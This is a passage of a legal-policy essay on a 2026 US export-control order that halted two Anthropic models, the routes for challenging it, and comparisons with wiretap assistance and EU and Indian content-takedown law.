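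Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a customer query a model counts as a release of technology under export rules. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

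The government's most promising reply is that users can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce part of the model, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The analogy isn't perfect, but it suggests that the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not been enough in the past for the rule to apply. Distillation would also be a much better reason to cut off bulk users than to cut off everyone.

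Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He separated three things the government might be trying to control. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the flaw. Some of the model's answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. Access to the running model was the hardest to fit. To justify banning all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

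Rozenshtein published his analysis on 15 June, a day before the text of the letter became public. The text weakens his second theory, because Lutnick restricted the two models by name and didn't mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Otherwise the two analyses are closer than they look. Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use is an export, and pointed out that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote access. Its supporters presumably thought that existing law fell short. He used "plausible" to mean that a real statute arguably authorized the order, and a facial check can't establish much more than that. The Harvard Law Review essay has the better argument on whether the order was actually lawful.

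Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) If he was right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its customers and restricted only the foreign employees who could access the weights, but doing so would have risked prosecution if he was wrong.

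An exemption may also apply. Section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law, protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from certain government controls. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code forbids the Secretary to use the section's emerging-technology power on anything described in section 1702(b). This limit therefore applies to one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

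### Routes of challenge

An is-informed letter takes effect at once, so the company complies first and contests the order afterwards. None of the routes below suspends the order automatically.

The quickest way to challenge an order is to ask the Commerce Department to reconsider it. The regulation that Lutnick cited contains no procedure for this, but a general appeals rule, Part 756 of the export regulations, appears to let a company appeal to the under secretary. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the department grants a stay. In June, Anthropic would have had to ask the under secretary, Kessler, to overrule Lutnick, his own superior, so its direct talks with Lutnick were probably more promising. Reconsideration can be slow when there is no political reason to hurry. Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on its export blacklist in July 2020. The company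 petitioned for relief and was still on the list two years later.

A company can also apply for the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to tell it everything they know about any military intelligence use of the item, and it reviews applications with a presumption of denial. This procedure makes some sense for equipment with a named buyer, but a developer whose service is open to the public would be asking permission to deal with huge numbers of people it can't identify.

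Export orders are unusually hard to challenge in court. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Section 4821, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export control functions from most of the APA, including the usual duty to give notice and take comments, the usual grounds of judicial review, and the provision that lets a court postpone an agency's action while it considers the case. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 also exempted Commerce from judicial review under the APA.

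Courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the company argued that the statute allowed blacklisting over weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, where an earlier panel had compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in American football, rejected the argument. Judge Katsas explained that the challenger must show that Congress did not expressly rule out review, that no other procedure is available, and that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The error must be "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so".

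Katsas also gave the government two advantages that it could have used in June. Courts owe the executive extra deference on national security. And a catch-all clause in the statute lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the export control law, unless a law prohibits it. A challenger would therefore have to find a law that prohibits the order, because showing that Congress had never authorised the government to switch off a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

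This changes which objections to the letter are worth making in court. The argument about "release" is persuasive, but it relies heavily on the department's own regulations and BIS's explanations of them. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. A challenger would probably do better with limits that Congress wrote into section 4817, such as the public comment period and the exemption for informational materials. Even then, the government could still rely on the regulation and the catch-all clause.

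A company that wants to restore the model quickly also needs a preliminary injunction, which would act as a stay. It has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. An AI developer might prove the harm easily and still lose, because its claim has to meet the *ultra vires* standard.

Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label is an example of fuller review. The government had to file the record behind its decision, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The judge found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But judges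 can disagree even with a fuller record. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that a divided appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and that the company asked the court to reconsider.

The last route is public objection. It has no legal effect, and in June it annoyed the officials Anthropic needed to persuade. But it matters more for export orders than for most others, because the Commerce Department doesn't publish is-informed letters. If the company keeps quiet, its customers may never learn there is an order to challenge.

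### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not take the export order to court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When asked for comment, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

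Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the main sanctions statute and the APA allow. Its complaint also raised the exemption for informational materials. Section 4821 would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim. But Legion did not have the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, since Anthropic had publicly named the order as its reason for cutting off access.

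The court never had to resolve any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, maintained that the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

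Anthropic therefore obeyed an order that looked valid on its face and still doesn't know whether the law required it to. A developer that receives a similar letter will be in much the same position, because checking that an order looks valid doesn't settle what the statute means, and a court may take longer to rule than the order lasts. The government also has little reason to seek a ruling. It wrote a general rule on remote access in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a rule about advanced chips and servers, not people using a hosted model. Hoefer warned that decisions made by private letter can become something like a rule before anyone has debated it. Kessler sounded comfortable with the precedent at the July hearing. S&P Global reported that he told the committee companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination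 of ...".

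## What wiretap law asks of telephone and internet companies

Congress has written much more detailed rules for wiretaps than for halting an AI model. Police have long needed telephone companies' help to listen to calls, and the law now divides the work fairly clearly. A judge usually decides whether a tap is justified, and the company checks the paperwork and connects the tap. The company's role is therefore close to the ministerial role with a facial check. The record since 2001 gives some idea of what companies do when officials seek their help without a judge's order.

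### Capability and authority

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, requires telephone carriers to make sure their networks can be wiretapped. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls, send copies to the government at another location, and supply the numbers dialled, all without disturbing the service or exposing other customers' calls.

CALEA doesn't itself allow anyone to listen to a call. A carrier equipped to tap a phone can do so only under "a court order or other lawful authorization", which has to come from some other law.

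Congress also limited officials' control over carriers' equipment. Officials may not dictate a particular design or forbid a carrier to adopt a new feature. A carrier can comply by meeting technical standards written by an industry association. A court can enforce the duty only if compliance is reasonably achievable and the police have no reasonable alternative. Carriers don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it.

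CALEA exempts "information services", which it defines as offering a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information over telecommunications. A hosted chatbot seems to fit that definition, so a similar duty for AI developers would probably need a new law, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

Under section 1004, an interception on a carrier's premises may begin only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, requires each one to put a senior officer in charge of meeting this requirement. Under the FCC's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021), staff need both legal authorisation and the carrier's own authorisation. An agency with a valid warrant therefore can't start the tap by itself. The employee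 has no say in whether the investigation is worthwhile, but someone outside the government sees each order and can notice if there isn't one.

### What the company checks

Telephone companies' duty to help with wiretaps dates from 1970. The Wiretap Act of 1968 let judges authorise taps but contained no provision on telephone companies. The FBI then asked a court to order a company to assist. The company would not consent, and a federal appeals court held that judges had no power to compel it. The legal scholar Samuel (2018) recounts in *The New Writs of Assistance* that Congress amended the act two months later.

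Section 2518(4), as amended, requires a company named in a wiretap order to supply "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" for the tap. The U.S. Code (1994) also entitles the company to reimbursement for reasonable expenses. An order lasts no longer than thirty days, and an extension needs a new application and new findings by the judge.

Section 2511(2)(a)(ii) of the U.S. Code (2023) allows a company to help the government if it receives either a court order signed by the authorising judge, or a written certification from the Attorney General or from an officer designated under the act's emergency provision. The certification must state that the law requires no warrant or court order, that all statutory requirements have been met, and that the government needs the specified assistance. Either document must set out what help the government wants and for how long.

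Suppose an FBI agent brings a carrier a letter asking it to tap a number for national security reasons. If only the agent has signed it, and no emergency designation applies, the carrier may not help. If the Attorney General has signed it and it contains the three statements, the carrier may help even though it can't tell whether they are true. The section permits a carrier to help when it receives a certification, whereas a court order under section 2518(4) compels it to. A carrier that distrusts a certification can ask the government to go to a judge.

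Illegal wiretapping is a crime that carries up to five years in prison and fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the law. Victims can also sue for damages. But section 2520(d), part of the Wiretap Act chapter of the U.S. Code (2024), makes good-faith reliance on a court order or a statutory authorisation a complete defence, and section 2511 bars suits against companies that assist under a valid order or certification.

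These rules work much like the protection that *Erskine v. Hohnbach* gave the tax collector. They give a company a strong reason to insist on the right document and very little reason to investigate the grounds for it. If Congress wanted AI developers to check only that an order is valid on its face and then obey, it could offer them similar protection. That protection would have to depend on the document. If it also covered companies that acted on a telephone call, they would have much less reason to ask for anything in writing.

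### The carriers that helped

The bargain came under strain after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications into and out of the United States without court orders when the agency believed one party belonged to Al Qaeda or a related group. He renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days, and Congress had not approved it.

AT&T joined within days of the programme's start in October 2001. Leaked NSA documents described the company as "highly collaborative", according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, and an AT&T engineer said the company had built a room that seemed to exist only for copying internet traffic to the agency. Samuel cites an internal NSA report that describes two telecommunications companies contacting the agency after the attacks to ask how they could help.

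The NSA also wanted records of who had called whom. When USA Today reported in May 2006 that carriers had handed these over, Verizon and BellSouth denied it, while AT&T said it had an obligation to assist government agencies (Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006)). The denials concerned call records and don't settle what the companies did about the interception of calls and messages.

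Customers sued AT&T over alleged mass surveillance in *Hepting v. AT&T*. In 2006, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the company could not reasonably have believed the alleged surveillance was legal. The judge essentially applied an exception for manifest illegality after the event.

Congress stopped the lawsuits in 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. Courts generally had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request, which had to state that the President had authorised the activity and that officials had found it lawful. The companies had such letters, but the Senate Intelligence Committee had reported in 2007 that one of them, covering less than sixty days, relied on the White House counsel's view of the law instead of the Attorney General's. The counsel isn't among the officials who can issue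 a certification under section 2511, so the companies should have caught the problem by reading the letter carefully. As far as the public record shows, they kept helping.

The Wiretap Act already protected a company that obtained the right document. The 2008 law also protected companies whose documents might not have been good enough, years after they had acted. Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that the carriers had acted in an emergency on written assurances from senior officials, and that they might hesitate in the next emergency if they had to pay for the government's legal mistakes. But a carrier that had turned the government away gained nothing from its caution, and the next company to receive a doubtful request could reasonably expect Congress to rescue it if it went along.

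### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, reportedly refused when officials asked in the autumn of 2001 for access to the records of its 15 million customers. The officials had neither a warrant nor approval from the special surveillance court. This account comes from the lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, as reported by the Associated Press in The Washington Times (2006). The lawyer said Nacchio asked whether the request had any legal authority and learned that it had none. Officials also showed a "disinclination" to use any legal process, according to the statement quoted by CBS News. Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would violate the privacy rules in the Telecommunications Act.

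If this is accurate, Qwest did no more than a facial check. It didn't have to decide whether the NSA's programme was useful, because nobody had given it an order.

In court papers unsealed in 2007, Nacchio alleged that the government had withdrawn a $200 million contract after Qwest declined to join an unidentified NSA programme at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks (Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*). A jury had just convicted him of insider trading, and he was using the lost contract to explain why he had been optimistic about Qwest when he sold his shares. The trial judge had ruled the matter irrelevant. The two dates may refer to separate approaches, but the court papers were too heavily redacted to tell. Qwest's refusal is fairly believable because it fits other reports from the time, but the evidence for retaliation is mainly the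 word of Nacchio, who was appealing his conviction.

### Yahoo's challenge

Under the Protect America Act of 2007, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could direct a company, without an individual warrant, to help with surveillance of people whom the government reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused to carry out such directives until a court had ruled. It argued mainly that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches.

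The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later published a chronology of the case (ODNI, 2014). The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on 21 November 2007 to compel Yahoo to comply with the directives. The court ruled the directives lawful on 25 April 2008, when the act had expired but the directives were still in force. Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay. The court denied the stay on 9 May, the same day the government moved to hold the company in contempt.

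The Justice Department wanted Yahoo fined at least $250,000 a day. The judge threatened a fine but was less specific about the amount, according to Talking Biz News. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance on 14 May. Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine* notes that the company had to start handing over data while its appeal was pending.

Yahoo lost the appeal on 22 August 2008. The court held that foreign intelligence work could fall outside the usual warrant requirement and that the government's safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. But it held that Yahoo had standing to argue for its customers' rights, which the government had disputed. The government filed some of its arguments for the judges alone, so Yahoo's lawyers had to answer briefs they could not fully read. According to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, the lawyers had expected to wait 25 years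 before they could talk about the case.

It is hard to say whether Yahoo's fight was worth it. According to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*, the government showed other technology companies documents from the case to persuade them to comply, so Yahoo's defeat probably made it harder for them to resist. ODNI points out that the FISA Amendments Act kept many of the safeguards the appeals court had relied on and added others, including a judge's finding before the government targets an American abroad. But Congress passed that law in July, a month before the appeals court ruled, so Yahoo deserves little credit for those safeguards.

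For AI developers, the timing of the Yahoo case matters more than its result. Yahoo refused to comply for more than five months while a judge considered the directives, and the government had to start the case. Anthropic had no such period in June 2026 because Lutnick's letter took effect without a judge's approval. A halt order that waited five months for a court would be useless against an urgent danger, but a court that could rule within a day or two would preserve much of the benefit of judicial review. The Wiretap Act already has a similar arrangement for certain emergencies, in which a designated officer can start a tap without an order but must apply to a judge within 48 hours.

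### When intruders use the equipment

Intruders can also use a wiretapping capability built into a network. In Athens, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions of Vodafone Greece and listened in on about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. *The Athens Affair*, by the engineers Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

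The Swedish company Ericsson supplied Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. It also sold two pieces of software for lawful wiretaps. One ran inside the switch, where it copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other gave Vodafone's staff a screen for entering each authorised tap and kept a list of the entries. An auditor could compare this list with the taps actually running, and any tap missing from the list would be a strong sign of trouble.

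Vodafone received the copying software in a 2003 upgrade but had not bought the management software. Its switches could therefore tap phones, but it lacked the normal means of ordering or checking taps. In August 2004 the intruders installed patches in 29 blocks of the switch's code. The patches started taps directly, sent the copied calls to prepaid mobile phones, and hid the added software from routine inspection.

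The taps ran for about seven months. Ericsson found the rogue software only because Vodafone had asked it to investigate undelivered text messages. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software removed on 8 March 2005, which probably warned the intruders. The company later lost or destroyed several records that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Investigators never established whether the intruders had broken in from outside or had help from an insider.

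A US case is similar in some ways. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. They said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The agencies did not say that the hackers had used the carriers' wiretap equipment to listen to calls, so the Athens case is better evidence that outsiders can operate such equipment.

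Police use wiretaps to investigate serious crimes, so neither case shows that carriers should have no wiretap capability. But the Athens case shows that a rule requiring an employee to approve each tap is easy to defeat if the software can start a tap without that approval. A developer that builds a shutdown mechanism has the same problem, and would need to make approval a technical requirement and keep the log where the person operating the switch can't alter it.

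### Resistance within the law

Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) is the best-known account of why companies such as Yahoo and Apple resist. Scholars had worried that a few giant companies would make surveillance easier, because the government would need to persuade only a handful of executives. Rozenshtein, who was working at the Justice Department when he posted the draft, argued that such companies also have the money and the motive to hinder surveillance.

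He describes three ways companies can resist government surveillance. They can refuse voluntary help, do the minimum the law requires and litigate aggressively. They can design products that make surveillance harder. Apple did this with iPhone encryption, which led to its dispute with the FBI over writing new software. They can also campaign to change public opinion and the law. He argues that these methods bring Congress, the courts and other parts of the executive branch into decisions that investigators might otherwise make alone.

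In 2016, for example, Microsoft sued the government for routinely attaching indefinite gag orders to demands for customers' data, so the customers never found out. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case. The company could see the pattern because it received so many of the orders, while an individual customer could hardly have known there was anything to complain about.

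Rozenshtein has reservations about the second method. *Surveillance Intermediaries* concludes that companies weaken democratic control when they redesign their products on their own initiative in ways that prevent the government from using its lawful powers. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be publishing a model's weights, since no later order could recall the copies. A developer that keeps its model hosted and goes to court leaves the final decision to others.

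Samuel is much more pessimistic about resistance. He argues that existing law gives the government very broad powers to demand help, that Congress tends to add any powers that are missing, and that presidents have repeatedly bypassed the limits in secret. One of his examples is the 1970 amendment, in which Congress reversed the telephone company's court victory with little debate, in a provision labelled a "conforming amendment". Similarly, Microsoft persuaded an appeals court in 2016 that a US warrant could not reach emails stored in Ireland, but Congress changed the law in March 2018 and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot. Samuel would prefer to limit how much data companies collect.

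*Cooperation or Resistance?* complains instead that companies have no settled tendency to help or resist. Microsoft could easily obey the rule it sought in the Irish case because it stored customers' data near where they lived, while Google and Facebook moved data around the world and would have struggled to do so. Google refused the 2006 subpoena days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to repair its reputation. Western Union stopped sharing cables after Congress exposed the practice in the 1970s, but began cooperating informally with the government again after 2001.

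The critics are right that nobody should count on a company to refuse a bad order. Their evidence is weaker against the narrower claim that companies can force a decision by a court or Congress. Samuel's examples mostly show Congress changing the law after a company or a defendant had won, which is a legitimate way to settle the question, even if the 1970 debate was poor. Secret programmes are the harder case, because a company that cooperates quietly prevents anyone else from forcing a decision.

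### Where the comparison fails

A wiretap and a halt order give companies nearly opposite incentives. A carrier that taps a phone without authority may commit a crime, so its lawyers have a good reason to reject an informal request. A developer that switches off its own model at an informal request usually commits no crime, although it may break contracts with its customers. But the carrier recovers its expenses and keeps the customer, so it lacks the developer's commercial motive to find fault with an order.

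Another large difference is that the target of a wiretap isn't supposed to know about it, and the Wiretap Act generally forbids the company to reveal it. This secrecy is the best reason for letting a company such as Yahoo argue on its customers' behalf, because the customers can't do it themselves. When a model goes offline, its users notice. Legion LegalTech was in court eleven days after Lutnick's letter. Customers can bring their own case, though they still need the developer to tell them about the order.

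Intruders also pose a different danger when their interference is visible. The Athens taps were valuable because nobody noticed them for seven months. If someone hijacked a developer's shutdown mechanism, engineers would see the outage within minutes and could probably reverse it. The outage could still do great harm if a hospital or a power company was relying on the model.

A mistaken halt order also harms more people than a mistaken wiretap order. Wiretap law requires the company to isolate one subscriber's communications and interfere as little as possible with the service, so a bad order mostly harms the people on the tapped line. The order also expires within thirty days unless a judge extends it. Lutnick's letter had no end date, and Anthropic's attempt to comply with it cut off every customer using the two models.

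## What takedown law asks of online platforms

An order to remove a post resembles a halt order more closely than a wiretap order does. In both cases, the company withdraws something people were using, and they can usually see that it is gone. Governments also send many removal orders, so there is some evidence of how companies respond. The EU's rule on terrorist content gives a platform almost no room for judgment before it acts, while one of India's procedures formally allows a platform to refuse but makes refusing dangerous.

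### The EU's one-hour rule

Under the EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a platform to remove a post or block it throughout the EU. The platform must comply within one hour of receiving the order. An authority that has never sent the platform an order must explain the procedure to it at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency.

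The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets a standard form for removal orders. The authority must identify itself, sign electronically, cite the regulation, give the exact web address, explain why the material counts as terrorist content and describe how to appeal. It must send the order through a channel that proves who sent it and when. The European Commission keeps a public register of the authorities, so a platform can quickly check that a sender is genuine. Checking that an order is valid on its face should therefore take minutes. Lutnick's letter gave much vaguer reasons than this form requires.

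A platform may miss the deadline only if it cannot comply, for instance because of a technical failure that wasn't its fault, or if the order contains "manifest errors" or too little information to carry out. In either case the platform must promptly tell the authority, and the hour starts once the obstacle is gone or the authority has clarified the order.

The exception for "manifest errors" seems to be much narrower than a manifest-illegality exception. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reads the regulation as giving platforms no ground to refuse an order because of the nature of the content. If an authority mistakes a newspaper's report on a bombing for propaganda and orders its removal, the order is wrong, because the regulation exempts journalism. On FRA's reading, the platform must still take the report down within an hour and object afterwards. A platform could ask for clarification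 if the order gave a web address that leads nowhere.

Under this rule, the platform must comply first, but both it and the user can then challenge the order in the courts of the country that issued it. If the order came from a country other than the platform's EU base, they also have 48 hours to ask an authority in the base country to examine it. The authority then has 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. If it does, the order loses its legal effect and the platform must restore the post immediately. In effect, the EU has moved the manifest-illegality exception from the company to a second public authority. That authority must answer within days, whereas Yahoo waited five months for a first ruling on its challenge to its surveillance directives.

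Platforms must keep removed content for six months so that they can restore it. Member states set the penalties, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if it systematically or persistently misses the deadline. They can also penalise a platform that fails to restore a post after a successful challenge.

### What platforms do with the hour

FRA interviewed 62 people for a report published in January 2026, including officials who issue the orders, staff at companies that receive them, and outside experts. FRA doesn't claim they are representative. One company said it always removes the content first and reviews it later. Another said it would simply remove the content within minutes. A third had never received an order but expected to trust the authorities, as it does with government requests in general. Staff at some large companies said they try to assess the content first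 and often need to ask what the authority meant, but usually have to remove the content before they get an answer.

Small companies have fewer people to check orders and more to fear from a fine. An employee at one company described the attitude as "better safe than sorry". The regulation allows companies to check an order on its face, but some of these companies seem to comply almost automatically.

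Platforms have complied with most removal orders. In late November 2026, the Commission adopted an evaluation of the regulation that counted more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). As of April 2025, platforms had taken the content down in 92% of cases. Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, about half as many as the year before, and platforms failed to carry out only 0.8% of them, or about two orders, heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reported.

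None of this shows over-compliance, since a platform that obeys a correct order has done nothing wrong. Detecting over-removal would require examining the posts. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, comes closest to such a check. The evaluators reviewed documents, conducted 28 interviews, reconstructed the procedure in a workshop, and compared the Dutch authority with those of Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total. Platforms carried out almost all of them on time, and the evaluators found no sign of structural errors or systematic removal of lawful content.

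This is evidence against the view that a one-hour rule inevitably produces bad removals. The Dutch authority generally has several people assess each item, and it estimates that about three-quarters of the material flagged to it never leads to an order, because the material either falls into a grey area or is already offline. But nobody had filed an objection or appeal against a Dutch order, so no court had examined how the authority applies the definition. Interviews and documents are also more likely to reveal a careless procedure than a misjudged post.

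The two studies are compatible. Platforms' deference to an authority matters little when the authority does its work well, but when it is careless or has political motives, nobody stops a bad order before it takes effect. FRA points out that most authorities that issue orders are police or intelligence agencies, unlike the independent Dutch body.

A platform would also struggle to notice selective enforcement. By March 2025, about 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system concerned jihadist content and about 13% right-wing content. Some imbalance is reasonable, since jihadists carried out 24 of the EU's 58 terrorist attacks in 2024, including the deadliest. But FRA questions whether the authorities are paying enough attention to right-wing material. Each order could be correct on its own, so a platform that checks them one at a time would see nothing wrong. A developer would have the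 same difficulty with a government that issued halt orders only against companies it disliked.

### The much larger number of referrals

European authorities send platforms far more referrals than orders. A referral is an informal request that points out a post and leaves the platform to decide whether it violates the platform's own rules. Authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals in the same period that they issued about 3,400 orders, according to The Brussels Times. Officials told FRA that they often find referrals quicker and more practical.

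Referrals formally leave platforms far more room for judgment than orders do, but some of FRA's interviewees suspected that platforms remove referred posts without much thought because an order may follow. Once a platform has received two final orders within twelve months (an order becomes final if nobody appeals in time), its home authority can designate it as "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take further measures. A platform can avoid an order by removing the post when the referral arrives.

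Referrals also lack the regulation's safeguards, including the statement of reasons and the 72-hour review, yet authorities use them instead of the formal procedure most of the time. The Netherlands is one of the few member states that rely only on binding orders, and even there the evaluators recommended looking into referrals because they would save time. A law on halt orders could have the same weakness, because officials will be tempted to telephone first if that lets them avoid the evidence and signatures a formal order requires.

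The one-hour rule remains in force. The European Commission (2026) has said that it will consider revising the regulation in light of the evaluation.

### What a European order has to contain

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, covers all illegal content. The power to order a removal has to come from another EU law or from national law, not from Article 9 of the act. The act sets only minimum conditions for such orders (Council of the EU, 2022).

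A takedown order must cite its legal basis, identify the authority that issued it, and state why the content is illegal under a specific provision of law. It must also show where the content is and include information on how the platform and the user can seek redress. It must reach the platform's designated contact point in a language the platform has agreed to use, or with a translation of the main elements. Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10) — Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* reproduces the article that sets these requirements. The platform must then tell the authority, without undue delay, whether it acted and when. It must also tell the user about the order, the reasons for it and the ways to challenge it.

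A platform can't safely ignore an order just because it lacks one of these elements. According to the Council's text, the elements determine when a platform has to report back, while national law governs whether it has to remove the content. A company that receives an order without reasons may therefore not have to report back under Article 9 but still have to obey the order under national law. How much judgment it may exercise, and for how long, also depends mainly on national law, since Article 9 sets no deadline for removal.

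Two of the act's principles would suit halt orders well. The first is that an order's territorial reach may not exceed what its purpose strictly requires. In cross-border cases, the order should normally apply only in the issuing country, unless EU law makes the content illegal or the authority believes the rights at stake need wider protection. The second is that authorities should generally address an order to the company technically able to act against the specific content, so that lawful material stays up. For an AI model, that would usually be the developer rather than its cloud provider.

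The act now covers at least one AI product. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, which have extra duties and which it supervises directly. But Article 9 concerns specific items of illegal content, so it probably wouldn't apply to an order to switch off the model behind ChatGPT.

### India's two procedures

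Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order a platform to block content on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. The government must record its reasons in writing. A platform that disobeys faces a fine, and its staff face up to seven years in prison. Two ministries use this power, the electronics ministry under rules from 2009 and the broadcasting ministry under rules from 2021, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025).

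Officials also use section 79, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose that protection if it fails to remove unlawful content, as Digital Policy Alert's *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition* explains. Officials send notices under this section through an online portal called Sahyog. Formally, a platform that receives a notice can still leave the post up and defend it in court, but it would do so without its usual protection.

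X, formerly Twitter, challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, X argued that the government may order removals only under section 69A. It relied on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which India's Supreme Court upheld section 69A partly because of its procedural safeguards. If officials can get the same result with a notice under section 79, those safeguards protect very little. The government replied that the portal merely helped it coordinate action against unlawful content.

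Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected X's petition on 24 September 2025. *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a column in The Leaflet, quotes him calling the portal "an instrument of public good" and criticizes the judgment for paying only lip service to the constitutional limits on restricting speech. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the free speech rights in Article 19 of India's constitution (Suryavanshi, 2025, *Why X Says Karnataka HC's Ruling On Sahyog Portal 'Threatens' Free Speech*). Although an American court let Yahoo argue for its customers' rights, a foreign AI developer that received a halt order in India might not be able to rely even on its own rights.

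X appealed. To rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law, it told the court that it had complied with 26,641 (91.49%) of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. These figures don't show how many of the other 2,477 requests X refused on legal grounds, how many it couldn't carry out, or how often it removed less than officials wanted. X also had an obvious reason to present itself as obedient. Still, it was complying with most of these requests even though it was willing to sue the government over them.

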